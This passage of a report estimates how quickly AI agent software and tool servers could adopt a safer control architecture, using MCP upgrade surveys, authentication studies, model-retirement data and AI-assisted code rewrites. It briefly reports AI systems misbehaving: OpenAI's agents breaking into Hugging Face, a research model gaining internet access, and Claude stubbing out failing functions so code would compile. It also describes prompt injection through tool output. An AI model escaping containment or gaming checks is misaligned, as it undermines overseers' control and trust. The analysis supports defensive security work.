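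The comparison is too pessimistic about speed, however. Replacing a processor means buying hardware, and companies usually keep servers for several years. AI developers release new models every few months, so if researchers invented one that reliably separated instructions from data, hosted products could probably adopt it much faster than data centres replaced their chips. Harnesses and tool servers might still need changes to keep instructions and data separate before they reached the model.

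Replacing models quickly solves the problem only once there are models without the underlying weakness. New models of the current kind can resist more attacks, but they still have that weakness, just as newer chips remained vulnerable to Spectre. The short life of models is therefore weak evidence of how long researchers will need to find a complete fix, or of how quickly owners will change the software around the model.

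## Measurements of upgrades in deployed agent software

In July 2026, MCP's maintainers changed how agents connect to tool servers, which let researchers time an upgrade of agent software directly instead of inferring its speed from older technologies. Four months later, about 27 percent of the servers whose version outsiders could see supported the new method. During the fourth month, about 6 percent of the servers still on the old method switched, or under 3 percent by a stricter count. When providers retired models, an estimated 82 percent of migrations to other models happened after the shutdown, though the share was far lower in the one case with a firm date and a full year's notice.

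### MCP's stateless revision

Until July 2026, an email assistant had to open a session with a calendar server before it could add a meeting.

1. The assistant's software sent an opening message with the version of MCP it used and the features it supported.
2. The server replied with its own version and a session number.
3. The assistant attached that number to every later request, and the server used it to look up what the two had agreed.

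Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that this suited MCP's original purpose of connecting one application to a program on the same computer. It worked badly for a company running twenty copies of a server to handle heavy traffic, because the company had to either send each assistant back to the copy that held its session or keep a shared store of sessions that every copy could read.

The revision of 28 July removed the opening exchange and the session. Every request now carries the version, the assistant's identity and its features, so any copy of the server can answer it. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), this was one of the changes developers requested most, because they wanted servers that were more reliable and easier to scale.

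An assistant that uses only the new version of the Model Context Protocol can't connect to a server that accepts only the old one. The maintainers therefore allowed servers and assistants to support both. An assistant can try a new-style request first and fall back to the old opening message if the reply shows that the server is older. The protocol's versioning rules set no date for retiring old versions.

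The maintainers froze the text of the change on 21 May, which gave developers ten weeks to test it, and all four main official software libraries supported it on release day. GitHub had already updated its server, and Cloudflare's tools for building agents supported the new version from the first day. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, wrote in *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* that "the ecosystem adopted it almost immediately".

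*Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli drew a random sample of 400 servers from MCP's official registry about four weeks after the release and managed to probe 188 of them. Only three of those, or 1.6 percent, used the new version. This doesn't contradict the foundation's account, which listed large companies that run MCP at scale. Those companies may handle a great deal of traffic, while Sunkavalli's sample counted every server equally, regardless of how much it was used.

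### Tool servers after three and four months

Wang and colleagues ran a larger survey. From the registry's list of 24 October 2026, they randomly selected 1,000 of the 31,276 active servers that anyone could contact over the web at a fixed address. They sent each server one new-style request and one old-style opening message, without logging in or using any tools. On 24 November they contacted the same 1,000 addresses again.

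| What the server accepted | 24 October | 24 November |
|---|---|---|
| Old version only | 499 | 400 |
| Both versions | 98 | 123 |
| New version only | 29 | 26 |
| Nothing without a login | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable | 40 | 119 |
| Unclear response | 42 | 57 |

Among the servers whose version was visible, the share that accepted only the old version fell from 79.7 percent (499 of 626) to 72.9 percent (400 of 549). Part of this fall occurred because 62 of the servers that accepted only the old version had become unreachable, 46 of them because of a connection fault at a single host. Among the 540 servers whose version was visible on both dates, the share accepting only the old version fell from 78.1 to 73.1 percent.

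That smaller fall came from 27 of the 422 servers that accepted only the old version in October and were still visible in November, so 6.4 percent moved in a month. Sixteen of the 27 were under one domain, which suggests that a single operator's decision accounted for more than half of the moves. Large providers led the move to post-quantum encryption in much the same way.

Some of the 27 may not have upgraded. In October, 17 of them, including all 16 under that domain, required a login for the new-style request but accepted the old-style request without one. They may already have supported the new version and only relaxed their login rules later. According to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*, MCP's own client library also does not treat a refused login as evidence of which version a server uses. Excluding all 36 servers that behaved this way in October leaves 10 moves among 386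 servers, or 2.6 percent.

All 27 servers added support for the new version and kept support for the old one. In November, only 26 of the 549 visible servers accepted the new version alone. If the change had closed a security hole, an attacker could still have used the old version on more than 95 percent of the visible servers.

Dual support also removes most of the pressure to upgrade. The official libraries stayed compatible with older software, so most server owners could stay connected without doing anything. Wang and colleagues advise makers of agent software to keep the old opening message as a fallback if they want to reach most servers. This is sensible for each maker, but while makers follow the advice, the owner of an old server loses nothing by waiting. The programming language Python offers a precedent. In a study cited by Wang and colleagues, 49 of 51 Python applications still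 worked with version 2 about eight years after version 3 came out.

Many servers also lacked earlier updates. The old-style message in the November survey requested the version of MCP released a year before. Of the 523 servers that accepted the message, 185 (35 percent) replied with an older one, presumably because they did not support the requested version. Seventeen replied with the original version from November 2024. The software that agents run on can lag too. An earlier study, also cited by Wang and colleagues, found that in August 2025 only 95 of 341 MCP clients supported a connection method introduced that March.

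The number of servers on the old version may have kept growing after the revision. At least 581 of the 1,000 servers first appeared in the registry after Sunkavalli's test in late August, so at most 419 were listed by then. Since 499 accepted only the old version in October, at least 80 of those joined the registry a month or more after the new version came out, and the real number is probably much higher. Some may have been running before their owners listed them. With Amazon's metadata service, by contrast, new servers were much more likely than old ones to have the safer setting. MCP had library support for the new version on the first day, but this did not make it the default for every new server.

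### How long the rest would take

The constant-rate formula turns these monthly rates into rough durations. At 6.4 percent a month, half the servers have moved after ln(0.5)/ln(0.936), or about 10.5 months. The table also includes both ends of the 95 percent interval for the 6.4 percent rate. Wang and colleagues calculated this interval to allow for servers under the same domain tending to move together.

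| Monthly rate | Basis | Half have moved | 90% have moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.4% | Upper end of the interval | 4 months | 13 months |
| 6.4% | 27 of 422 servers | 10.5 months | 35 months |
| 2.6% | 10 of 386 servers (stricter count) | 26 months | 87 months |
| 1.6% | Lower end of the interval | 43 months | 143 months |

The data are therefore compatible with 90 percent of servers moving in anywhere from about one year to about twelve. Even this range assumes a constant rate, which one month of observation can't establish. The rate could rise if popular agents began to drop the old version, or fall once the most attentive owners had moved, as it did with post-quantum encryption. Wang and colleagues plan a third survey around 24 December 2026, which will give a first indication of whether the rate is changing.

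The table covers only upgrades, but old servers also leave the installed base when their owners shut them down. Excluding the host with the connection fault, 16 of 453 old-only servers (3.5 percent) became unreachable during the month. If all 16 had closed for good, closures would have removed more old servers than upgrades did under the stricter estimate. Together, closures and upgrades would then remove about 6 percent of old servers a month and halve the group in roughly 11 months. Some of the 16 will probably return, so halving would probably take longer. Even so, owners abandoning old servers may account for a good part of any retrofit of tool servers.

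### Why a scaling upgrade is an imperfect guide to a safety retrofit

The stateless revision mainly made servers cheaper and easier to run. GitHub could remove a database that its server wrote to each time an agent connected and read from on every request. Manufact, which hosts thousands of MCP servers, found that the new library made its software package about 83 percent smaller and 25 percent faster. Owners of busy servers therefore had a commercial reason to upgrade, but someone running a single copy for a few users gained very little.

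The revision included some security measures. For example, a server may now ask the user a question only while it is handling a request from that user's agent. But an agent can still read a tool's output as instructions, so prompt injection remains a problem. The revision also created new risks. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarises a warning from the internet company Akamai that attackers may alter information that servers used to store themselves and now leave with the agent's software. A gateway might also approve a request based on its header while the server acts on something different in the body. Servers are supposed to reject such mismatches, but the protection works only if every server does so. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) likewise argues that the revision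 moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines they run.

These differences make it hard to know whether a safety retrofit would be faster or slower. Owners would have more to do. Updating a library can change the format of a request, but owners would have to decide who may read a company's mail and which actions need a person's approval. Some replacement designs would also make agents less useful, whereas the stateless revision took away little that owners wanted. However, nobody pressured server owners to adopt this revision, and they would have a much stronger reason to act if the main agents would not connect to unsafe servers. The measured rates are best read as the pace of a voluntary upgrade with the software ready on the first day. A voluntary retrofit that demanded more of each owner would probably be slower.

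### Authentication on tool servers

MCP's maintainers have been adding authentication while the protocol is already in use, so authentication is a closer match for a safety retrofit. A calendar server without authentication lets anyone on the internet use its tools. For authentication, MCP relies on OAuth, a widely used system that lets a person give one program access to an account on another service without sharing the password.

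| Version of MCP | Main change to authentication |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No requirement for servers reached over the internet |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 becomes the standard method, and agent software can register itself automatically |
| June 2025 | The credentials that OAuth issues must be tied to a particular server, which must check them |
| November 2025 | A new way to register agent software becomes the preferred one |
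| July 2026 | Agent software must check which login service sent a reply, if the reply names one |

Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up. Wang and colleagues found that a third of the servers answered with a version more than a year old, which supports the warning, although a server's version does not prove which login checks it makes.

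Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive count in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find 28,715 possible servers and confirmed 7,973 of them by sending MCP's opening message. Of the confirmed servers, 40.55 percent had no authentication, 29 percent relied on a fixed key or token, and 30.45 percent used OAuth. Two researchers checked 100 of the confirmed servers by hand and found only one that was not a genuine MCP server.

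Most of the servers without a login that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But on one that a company had meant for internal use, anyone who connected could read more than 5,000 records with customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or office addresses.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8 percent of 414 servers tested in July 2026 did not use OAuth, well above Zhou and colleagues' 40.55 percent. Much of the gap arises because Zhou and colleagues' figure counts only servers without authentication, and a server protected by a fixed key has authentication but not OAuth. In their sample, 69.55 percent of servers lacked OAuth.

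| Study | Where it found the servers | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Two search engines for internet-connected machines | No authentication | 40.55% of 7,973 |
| Zhou and colleagues | The same | No OAuth | 69.55% of 7,973 |
| Padilla | Eleven sources, including code sites and MCP directories | No OAuth | 91.8% of 414 |
| Wang and colleagues | MCP's official registry | Revealed its version without a login | 62.6% of 1,000 |

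The remaining gap probably reflects which servers each study could reach. Padilla tested how the servers' tools behaved, which is easiest for an outsider when no login is needed. Servers also disappeared faster from Padilla's sample, where 41.6 percent of those confirmed in one survey were gone three days later. In Wang and colleagues' sample from the official registry, about 11 percent of the visible servers became unreachable in a month, or under 4 percent if the faulty host is excluded. Many servers in Padilla's sample were evidently short-lived experiments, whose owners had little reason to set up a login.

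Counting addresses also gives more weight to companies that list many servers. When Wang and colleagues kept only one server for each full host name, the old-only share for November fell from 72.9 to 68.3 percent. None of these samples covers servers inside company networks, which outsiders can't reach, so they are better evidence about public servers than about internal ones, such as those that handle payroll.

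Each of the four shares describes the state of a sample, not how many of its servers changed, so none is a transition rate. Wang and colleagues contacted the same servers twice but saw no clear move towards logins. Eight servers whose version was visible in October hid it behind a login in November, and six did the reverse. The counts by Padilla and by Zhou and colleagues show that a large share of public servers did not use OAuth well over a year after it became the standard method.

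### An old registration method that remains in use

Before an agent can use OAuth, its software has to register with the server's login system. Since March 2025, MCP has supported automatic registration, which lets any program register itself. The owner of a calendar server, for example, doesn't have to approve each email assistant by hand, but an attacker's program can register too. Under the method preferred since November 2025, the software's maker publishes a description of the software at a web address the maker controls, and the login system reads it from there.

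The maintainers kept automatic registration as a fallback. Bucknall and colleagues cite a finding that 96.6 percent of tested servers had flaws in this method. The figure comes from the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues could test fully, all of which had at least one authentication flaw of some kind. It does not apply to all servers that use OAuth. Zhou and colleagues started with 2,428 of those servers, kept the 1,118 that offered automatic registration, and then dropped 316 because company access controls blocked the researchers. The final sample therefore left out many of the best-protected servers.

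In July 2026 the maintainers deprecated automatic registration, which means that new software should not adopt it. They had previously retired features case by case, as Model Context Protocol explained when proposing a common policy. The new policy normally gives owners at least twelve months before removal. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features*, the maintainers can remove automatic registration from the first version released on or after 28 July 2027, or from a later one. By then, at least 20 months will have passed since the better method became the preferred one. Removing a feature from the specification will not remove it from anybody's server. An older way of connecting to servers, which MCP replaced in March 2025, is still listed as deprecated, and no features are listed as removed.

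### A change to the libraries that Anthropic declined

The dispute between OX Security and Anthropic over how MCP starts local tool servers is a case where each product has to be repaired separately. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* describes how the agent's software runs the start command before checking whether the program it started is an MCP server. If an attacker has substituted a different command, the check fails, but only after that command has run.

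OX Security wanted the official libraries to accept only commands that were on an approved list or declared in advance. Anthropic declined, and OX reported the problem to more than 30 projects one by one. OX's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, lists ten affected products, three of which had a patch (Tom's Hardware counted only two of these as patched). Agent Zero, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, had no patch. Even when a self-hosted agent has a patch, every owner still has to install it.

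OX, which sells protection against the flaw, claimed that a change to the libraries would have instantly protected every project that uses them. This is hard to believe, because all four main libraries supported the stateless revision on its first day, yet only 1.6 percent of the servers in Sunkavalli's sample used it four weeks later. A project benefits from a new library only after its developers install it and release their own update. But OX was right that a central fix would have spared dozens of teams from writing their own patches, and that new projects would have been safe from the start.

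### What happens when a provider retires a model

Companies that build agents on a provider's interface face a different kind of upgrade. When the provider retires a model, requests to it eventually fail, and the company has to choose another. To study how developers react, Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes made between 2024 and September 2026 whose descriptions mentioned moving away from a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model or interface. Kim found 22,555 changes and matched 5,139 of them to a retirement in the providers' official lists. Two people read 300 of the matched changes and judged only 62 percent to be genuine migrations, so Kim corrected the main results for these errors.

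An estimated 82 percent of genuine migrations away from retired models came after the shutdown date. The median migration came 39 days after shutdown. Of the late migrations, only 27 percent came within a month of shutdown and 55 percent within three months. Popular projects migrated no faster than obscure ones. Eighty-five projects that had been through an earlier retirement were late just as often the next time, but they fixed the problem sooner.

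Late migrations did not always mean that an application had broken. The two readers classed 40 percent of them as repairs to a working product and 45 percent as planned changes with no sign of a failure. Most of the rest only tidied up lists of models. Some developers had probably stopped using the old model before they removed its name from their code.

Migrations were late less often when the provider gave longer notice. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for the models in the study, and 89 percent of migrations away from them were late. The share was 66 percent across OpenAI's models and interfaces. These included the Assistants API, which companies used to build assistants. OpenAI gave a year's notice for that API, and about 13 percent of migrations away from it were late. Kim estimates that each doubling of the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly 60 to 65 percent.

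The figure for the Assistants API is probably too low, because OpenAI shut it down on 26 August 2026 and Kim's data end about a month later. Suppose 100 migrations had happened by then, 13 of them late. If those 13 were only 27 percent of the eventual late migrations, as with other retirements, there will be about 48 late ones out of 135, or 36 percent. That is still far better than the results for short notices.

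It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the longer notice. Leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting part of an application, which may have prompted developers to plan ahead. Kim's estimate draws on thousands of code changes but only 13 retirements, and every change within a retirement had the same notice. The pattern across those 13 is fairly weak. For example, OpenAI gave six months' notice before retiring one model that could read images, yet 97 percent of migrations were late.

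How firm the shutdown date is may also affect when developers migrate. In early March 2026 Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June. Developers made 23 to 29 recorded migrations away from it a week from February to July, with no rush before either date. But after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, migrations in the following week were 25 times the earlier weekly average. Kim could not tell whether Google had withdrawn its model gradually or the sampled projects depended on it less.

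Most migrations required little work. The median change added 14 lines of code and removed six, but the effort depended heavily on the type of application.

| Type of application | Migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added | Made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Agent or other use of tools | 506 | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Searches documents before answering | 307 | 7 | 155 | 58% |
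| Uses a specially trained version of the model | 62 | 14 | 693 | 65% |

The late shares in the table are uncorrected, and Kim inferred the types from the code that changed. Agents needed about ten times as many new lines of code as simple applications, but their developers were late equally often. A shortage of programming help did not obviously cause the delay either, since 43 percent of all the matched changes had an AI coding assistant as a named co-author. Many developers could have made the change in an afternoon but did not make it until the old model was gone.

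The few projects that already sent their requests through a layer that made it easier to switch models did not migrate more punctually either, and 70 percent of their migrations were late. The layer reduced the work of switching but did not remind developers to switch. Only 4.5 percent of the change descriptions mentioned a test suite, so many developers may have switched models without checking systematically whether the new one behaved differently. For an agent, such a check should include whether the new model still asks for approval before it sends an email.

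In about 8 percent of the genuine migrations, the application failed without showing an error. A program for identifying dog breeds, for example, answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A retrofit of agents' controls could fail in the same way if a company's code kept running when a safety check was missing. The company might then believe it had migrated while its email assistant was sending unchecked messages.

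The study covers only projects with public code, and only changes whose descriptions named the old model, which limits its use for estimating how long a retrofit takes. It omits developers who switched early without naming the old model, so it overstates the share who switched late. It also omits abandoned projects, which were never migrated, so it doesn't measure how many projects stayed on the old model.

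Retiring a model also puts more pressure on owners than most safety retrofits would, because the old model stops working. Even so, many developers of business agents need weeks or months after the switch-off to respond. A provider that wanted its customers to adopt a new control architecture could apply the same pressure by closing the interface the old one depends on. The experience with the Assistants API suggests giving a year's notice and a firm date.

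Owners of tool servers rarely give users this warning. The software blog API Evangelist (2026) examined 369 code repositories for MCP servers that companies built for their own products and found only one whose introductory file mentioned an end date.

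## Case reports of fast rebuilding by a single owner

In 2026 several companies used AI to rebuild large programs in far less time than they once would have needed. One engineer had Anthropic's Claude translate about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, and GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. Past timelines are therefore a poor guide to how long a single owner now needs to rewrite a system it fully controls. They remain more useful for migrations with many owners, where much of the delay came from steps other than coding. If coding takes 6 months of a 20-month migration, making the coding ten times faster saves only 5.4 months.

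| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot runtime | Amazon's example agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Translate 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust | Rebuild as more than 800,000 lines of Rust | Move 20 agents to a new platform |
| Time | 11 days until the new code replaced the old | About 14.5 weeks | About 2.5 hours, plus 65 minutes of hardening |
| People | One engineer | One lead engineer and a supporting team | One person, part-time |
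| AI cost | About $165,000 at list prices | About $120,000 | – |
| Tests | More than a million existing checks | Automated tests and human review | None before, 265 after |
| Owner's estimate without AI | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two | About 40 engineer-days |

### Bun

Bun runs software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Anthropic bought it in December 2025 and uses it to run its coding assistant, Claude Code. Bun was written in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory much as C does. Bun's creator was tired of fixing memory errors one at a time and wanted a memory-safe language (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). The translation to Rust took four steps.

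1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude wrote the results down as a guide.
2. After a trial on three files, copies of Claude translated all 1,448. Two other copies checked each change and looked for reasons why it was wrong.
3. The copies, about 64 at a time, worked through some 16,000 errors that Rust's compiler had found.
4. They ran Bun's existing tests and fixed the failures until every test passed on all six platforms.

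The tests made this speed possible. Bun's developers had written them in a third language, so the tests could run unchanged on the new version, and any difference from the old behaviour was probably a mistake. A safety retrofit, however, changes behaviour on purpose. If a new architecture stops an email assistant from sending mail after it has read a stranger's message, some old tests should fail, and a person has to decide which ones.

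Some of the mistakes would have been serious in a safety system. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude at first replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. The finished port also introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One arose because a necessary step sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the feature worked in the developers' test builds but broke in the released ones. The same kind of fault could disable an agent's approval check.

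The new code replaced the old on 14 May 2026, and Claude Code began using it on 17 June. But on 19 July, Willison (2026) noted that Bun itself had still released it only as a preview. The work had begun 77 days earlier, and the translation took 11 of those days. If translating by hand had taken a year and the later steps had taken the same 66 days, the whole job would have taken about 14 months, and translation would have been 85 percent of it. AI saved so much time because translation would have been most of the job, and one team controlled the rest.

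### GitHub and Amazon

GitHub's project is closer to a retrofit of agents, because the Copilot runtime is an agent harness that manages sessions, tools, connections to MCP servers and requests to models. GitHub wanted a faster version that other programs could embed. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the work took 128 separate code changes. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the developers replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases along the way, so users never had to switch to a wholly new version at once. Microsoft likewise moved the runtime of another agent, Copilot Cowork, to Rust while it was in use, according to *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026).

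GitHub advertised its rebuild as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense, because teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other programs. The lead engineer, Stephen Toub, estimated his own share at roughly three weeks of work. No human read all 800,000 lines. That may be acceptable for a port with good tests, but someone should read the part of a control architecture that allows or refuses actions. Owners could also prove that part correct by computer, as RANDORI's developers did for the software that enforces its labels.

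Amazon's project changed the architecture of the agents themselves. AWS's *Mass-migrating AI agents to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes moving 20 of the 38 agents in an open-source healthcare catalogue off the older Bedrock Agents Classic platform. One person first moved four agents one at a time, taking 15 to 45 minutes each, and turned the method into a template. AI agents then moved the other 16 simultaneously in 42 minutes. Fixing 48 security findings, preparing the agents for deployment and deleting about 9,000 lines of old code took another 65 minutes. The total was about 3.7 hours.

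The new platform can route an agent's tool requests through a gateway that holds the passwords and applies access rules. This provides part of a checking layer, but an attacker's text can still reach the model. The old agents had no automated tests, so Amazon had no ready-made way to check that the new ones behaved the same way. The catalogue consists of examples for customers to copy, so a hospital that had adapted one would still have to migrate its own copy, with its own patient records, permissions and staff.

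### OpenAI's training controls

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards on its own systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for urgency: its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an upcoming model showed early signs of reaching the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The new monitoring increased computing use by about 20 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

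These measures did not prevent another incident. In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

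The pause lasted 11 days, though some of the work may have happened before or after it. OpenAI could move this quickly because it owned the training systems, could stop using them while it changed them, and did not have to persuade customers to install anything. A company that runs a hosted agent has similar control over its software, but switching the agent off for 11 days would interrupt its customers' work.

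### Why the published cases are unusually fast

Companies are more likely to write about projects that went well. Suppose 100 companies try to rebuild an agent with AI, and 20 finish within three months. If half of those 20 publish an account, but only 5 percent of the other 80 do, readers will see 10 fast projects and 4 slow or failed ones. About 71 percent of the published cases will be fast, compared with 20 percent of all attempts.

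The companies in these reports also sell the tools they used. Sumner works for Anthropic, GitHub sells Copilot, and Amazon sells both the coding tool and the new platform. The companies themselves estimated how long the work would have taken by hand, and nobody ran a comparison. The elapsed times may still be right, and the cases are good evidence that such speed is possible, but they don't reliably show how often an ordinary company would achieve it. Access to the tools can also vary. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that US export controls made the model Sumner had used unavailable for a time.

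Microsoft once set an even bolder target in a job advertisement of one million lines of code per engineer per month. Van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise systems of several million lines in months. Bun's port ran at nearly 1.5 million lines a month, so the objection no longer holds for coding speed. The objection is more convincing for the old systems of banks and governments, which van Deursen had in mind, because few of them have tests as thorough as Bun's or a single team that understands the whole program.

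Results were less impressive in Kim's study of retired models, which covered a broader sample. Most migrations came after the shutdown, even though many developers had help from an AI assistant.

### How much time faster coding can save

Suppose a migration takes *T* months and coding makes up a share *s* of that time. If AI makes coding *k* times faster and nothing else changes, the new duration is

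*T* × (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

If coding accounts for 30 percent of a 20-month migration, it takes 6 months and the other steps take 14. Making coding ten times faster cuts the 6 months to 0.6, which shortens the migration by 5.4 months to 14.6. Even if coding took no time, the migration would still take 14 months.

| Share of the 20 months spent on coding | Total if coding is ten times faster | Total if the other steps also take half as long |
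|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2 months | 9.2 months |
| 30% | 14.6 months | 7.6 months |
| 60% | 9.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 85% | 4.7 months | 3.2 months |

The 30 percent is only an illustration, and the true share varies widely. It was probably high for Bun, but it was close to zero for the many users of Amazon's metadata service who only needed to change a setting.

AI can shorten some of the other steps, including testing and review, but producing code faster can also create queues. Spotify uses an AI agent to make the same change across thousands of code repositories. *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (Mitic and Kelly-Fenton, 2026) describes bottlenecks in handling the agent's proposed changes and a drive to standardise the company's software so that the agent can work on it.

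The calculation assumes that the migration would have happened anyway, so it leaves out the important benefit of making new migrations practical. Sumner says that Bun's team would never have spent a year on the port by hand and would have kept fixing individual bugs instead. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) also says that a rewrite of this size would have taken too many resources before coding agents. By reducing the resources needed for coding, agents could make a retrofit worthwhile for more owners, even if each one still takes many months.

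### The work outside the code

An old program's code often doesn't contain everything people rely on. Osmani points out in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (2026) that other teams' expectations and past workarounds may not be recorded in the repository. When Downie moved a blogging program to a newer framework (*Making the migration affordable*, 2026), old web addresses and users' existing passwords still had to work. A company replacing its email assistant might discover that the accounts department depends on it to forward invoices. Its security team may have to approve the new permissions, and its contracts may promise clients a service that the safer assistant can't perform. Faster coding does little to shorten the negotiations over these issues.

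Much work can remain once a fix exists, as with the emergency fixes for PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. PHP's developers released the fixes on 21 October 2026, after security researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers had made their first attempts four days earlier, on 17 October.

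Owners then had to find out where they were running PHP. Sanabria, who followed the attacks, listed home routers, storage devices and office equipment among the devices that run it. The fixes covered versions 8.2 to 8.5, and Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that versions 8.1 and older get no official fix. Owners of those versions had to find a fix elsewhere or upgrade, which could break their websites.

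Checking the result was also hard. A fully patched server running Ubuntu, a common operating system, can still report an old PHP version number, as sonic0002 (2026) warns in *PHP2Shell*. The tracker relies on the versions that servers report, so it may count some patched servers as vulnerable. This problem would be worse for agents, because it is hard to tell from a version number whether a company has set sensible permissions.

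In the second week, Sanabria had seen no evidence of breaches and believed that none of the public attack code worked. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gives a similar account. Owners had this extra time because the flaws were hard to exploit. They can't count on the same delay with prompt injection, which an attacker can attempt in plain English.

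Anthropic tried to give owners a head start through Project Glasswing. In April 2026 it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations so they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards, on 9 June, so the selected organisations had about two months to find and repair flaws first. Their customers would still need to install the repairs, much as server owners must wait for hardware makers to deliver the fix for the 18-year-old firmware flaw.

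Installation went faster where one party could update other people's systems. In July 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites. CybelAngel's *4 Things we Learned About WP2Shell This Week* says someone had found it with an AI model. Attacks began 90 minutes after the fix came out, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*. WordPress's security team forced automatic updates, and most affected sites were probably safe soon afterward, according to Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026).

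Falcon Internet's *wp2shell* (2026) estimates that about one in five affected sites still lacked the fix five weeks later. The estimate comes from a hosting company's blog, so it isn't very reliable. If it is roughly right, the fix spread much faster than the stateless revision of MCP, which only 27 percent of visible servers supported after almost four months. The WordPress fix was urgent and small, so a retrofit of agents would probably spread more slowly, even with forced updates.

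WordPress also cannot update code that isn't its own, such as PHP. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* found that more than 70 percent of the WordPress sites it could reach ran outdated versions of PHP. The maker of a self-hosted agent could build in automatic updates and replace the harness on most machines within weeks, but owners would still have to update the tool servers their agents use. Some owners would also turn off automatic updates if a new version stopped their agent from doing its job.

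## An estimate for AI agents from the past cases

Once a usable replacement is available, it could reach majority use within a year in hosted products, in two to five years in business agents, and in two to ten years in independently run tool servers. Self-hosted agents could take one to eight years, and some would never switch. These ranges are this report's own judgements based on the past cases, not measurements or published forecasts. Nobody knows when a usable replacement will be ready for agents that have to act on what strangers write.

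### Published timetables

The US standards agency NIST has a timetable for publishing advice on securing agents, but not for how quickly owners will follow it. In February 2026 it launched an initiative to support industry-led agent standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, it promised guidelines "in the months ahead" but gave no completion date. Eight months later, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) was still setting out principles for how agents should prove who they are. In November NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and invited comments until 18 December.

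A related NIST project is writing "control overlays", lists of security measures chosen for one kind of AI system, and its dates have slipped repeatedly. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January, NIST (2026) moved the first drafts to between April and June, put the volume on agents last of five, and planned to finish all five in 2027 if it had the resources. In May the manager in charge, Victoria Pillitteri, expected the agent draft in late summer or early autumn, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). On 20 October the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed no draft overlay for any kind of system. (A September executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

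The finished overlays would not require companies to change anything, since organisations can adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. Pillitteri also said of the guidance, "It's not a rip and replace", and described it as a way to add to existing systems. This favours adding layers that check existing agents over rebuilding the agents themselves.

AgentScout's *NIST CAISI* (2026) projects voluntary standards by late 2027, federal purchasing rules in the second quarter of 2028 and compulsory rules for high-risk uses by early 2029. It bases these dates on the EU's AI Act and NIST's earlier work on AI risk, not on an official plan. The EU has since postponed its main high-risk duties by sixteen months, and a similar delay would push the compulsory rules to mid-2030. Many owners would start the work only once the rules were compulsory, and US railroads took twelve years to finish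 installing train control after Congress required it. None of these sources estimates when most agents will run on a new control architecture.

### Forecasting from a few chosen cases

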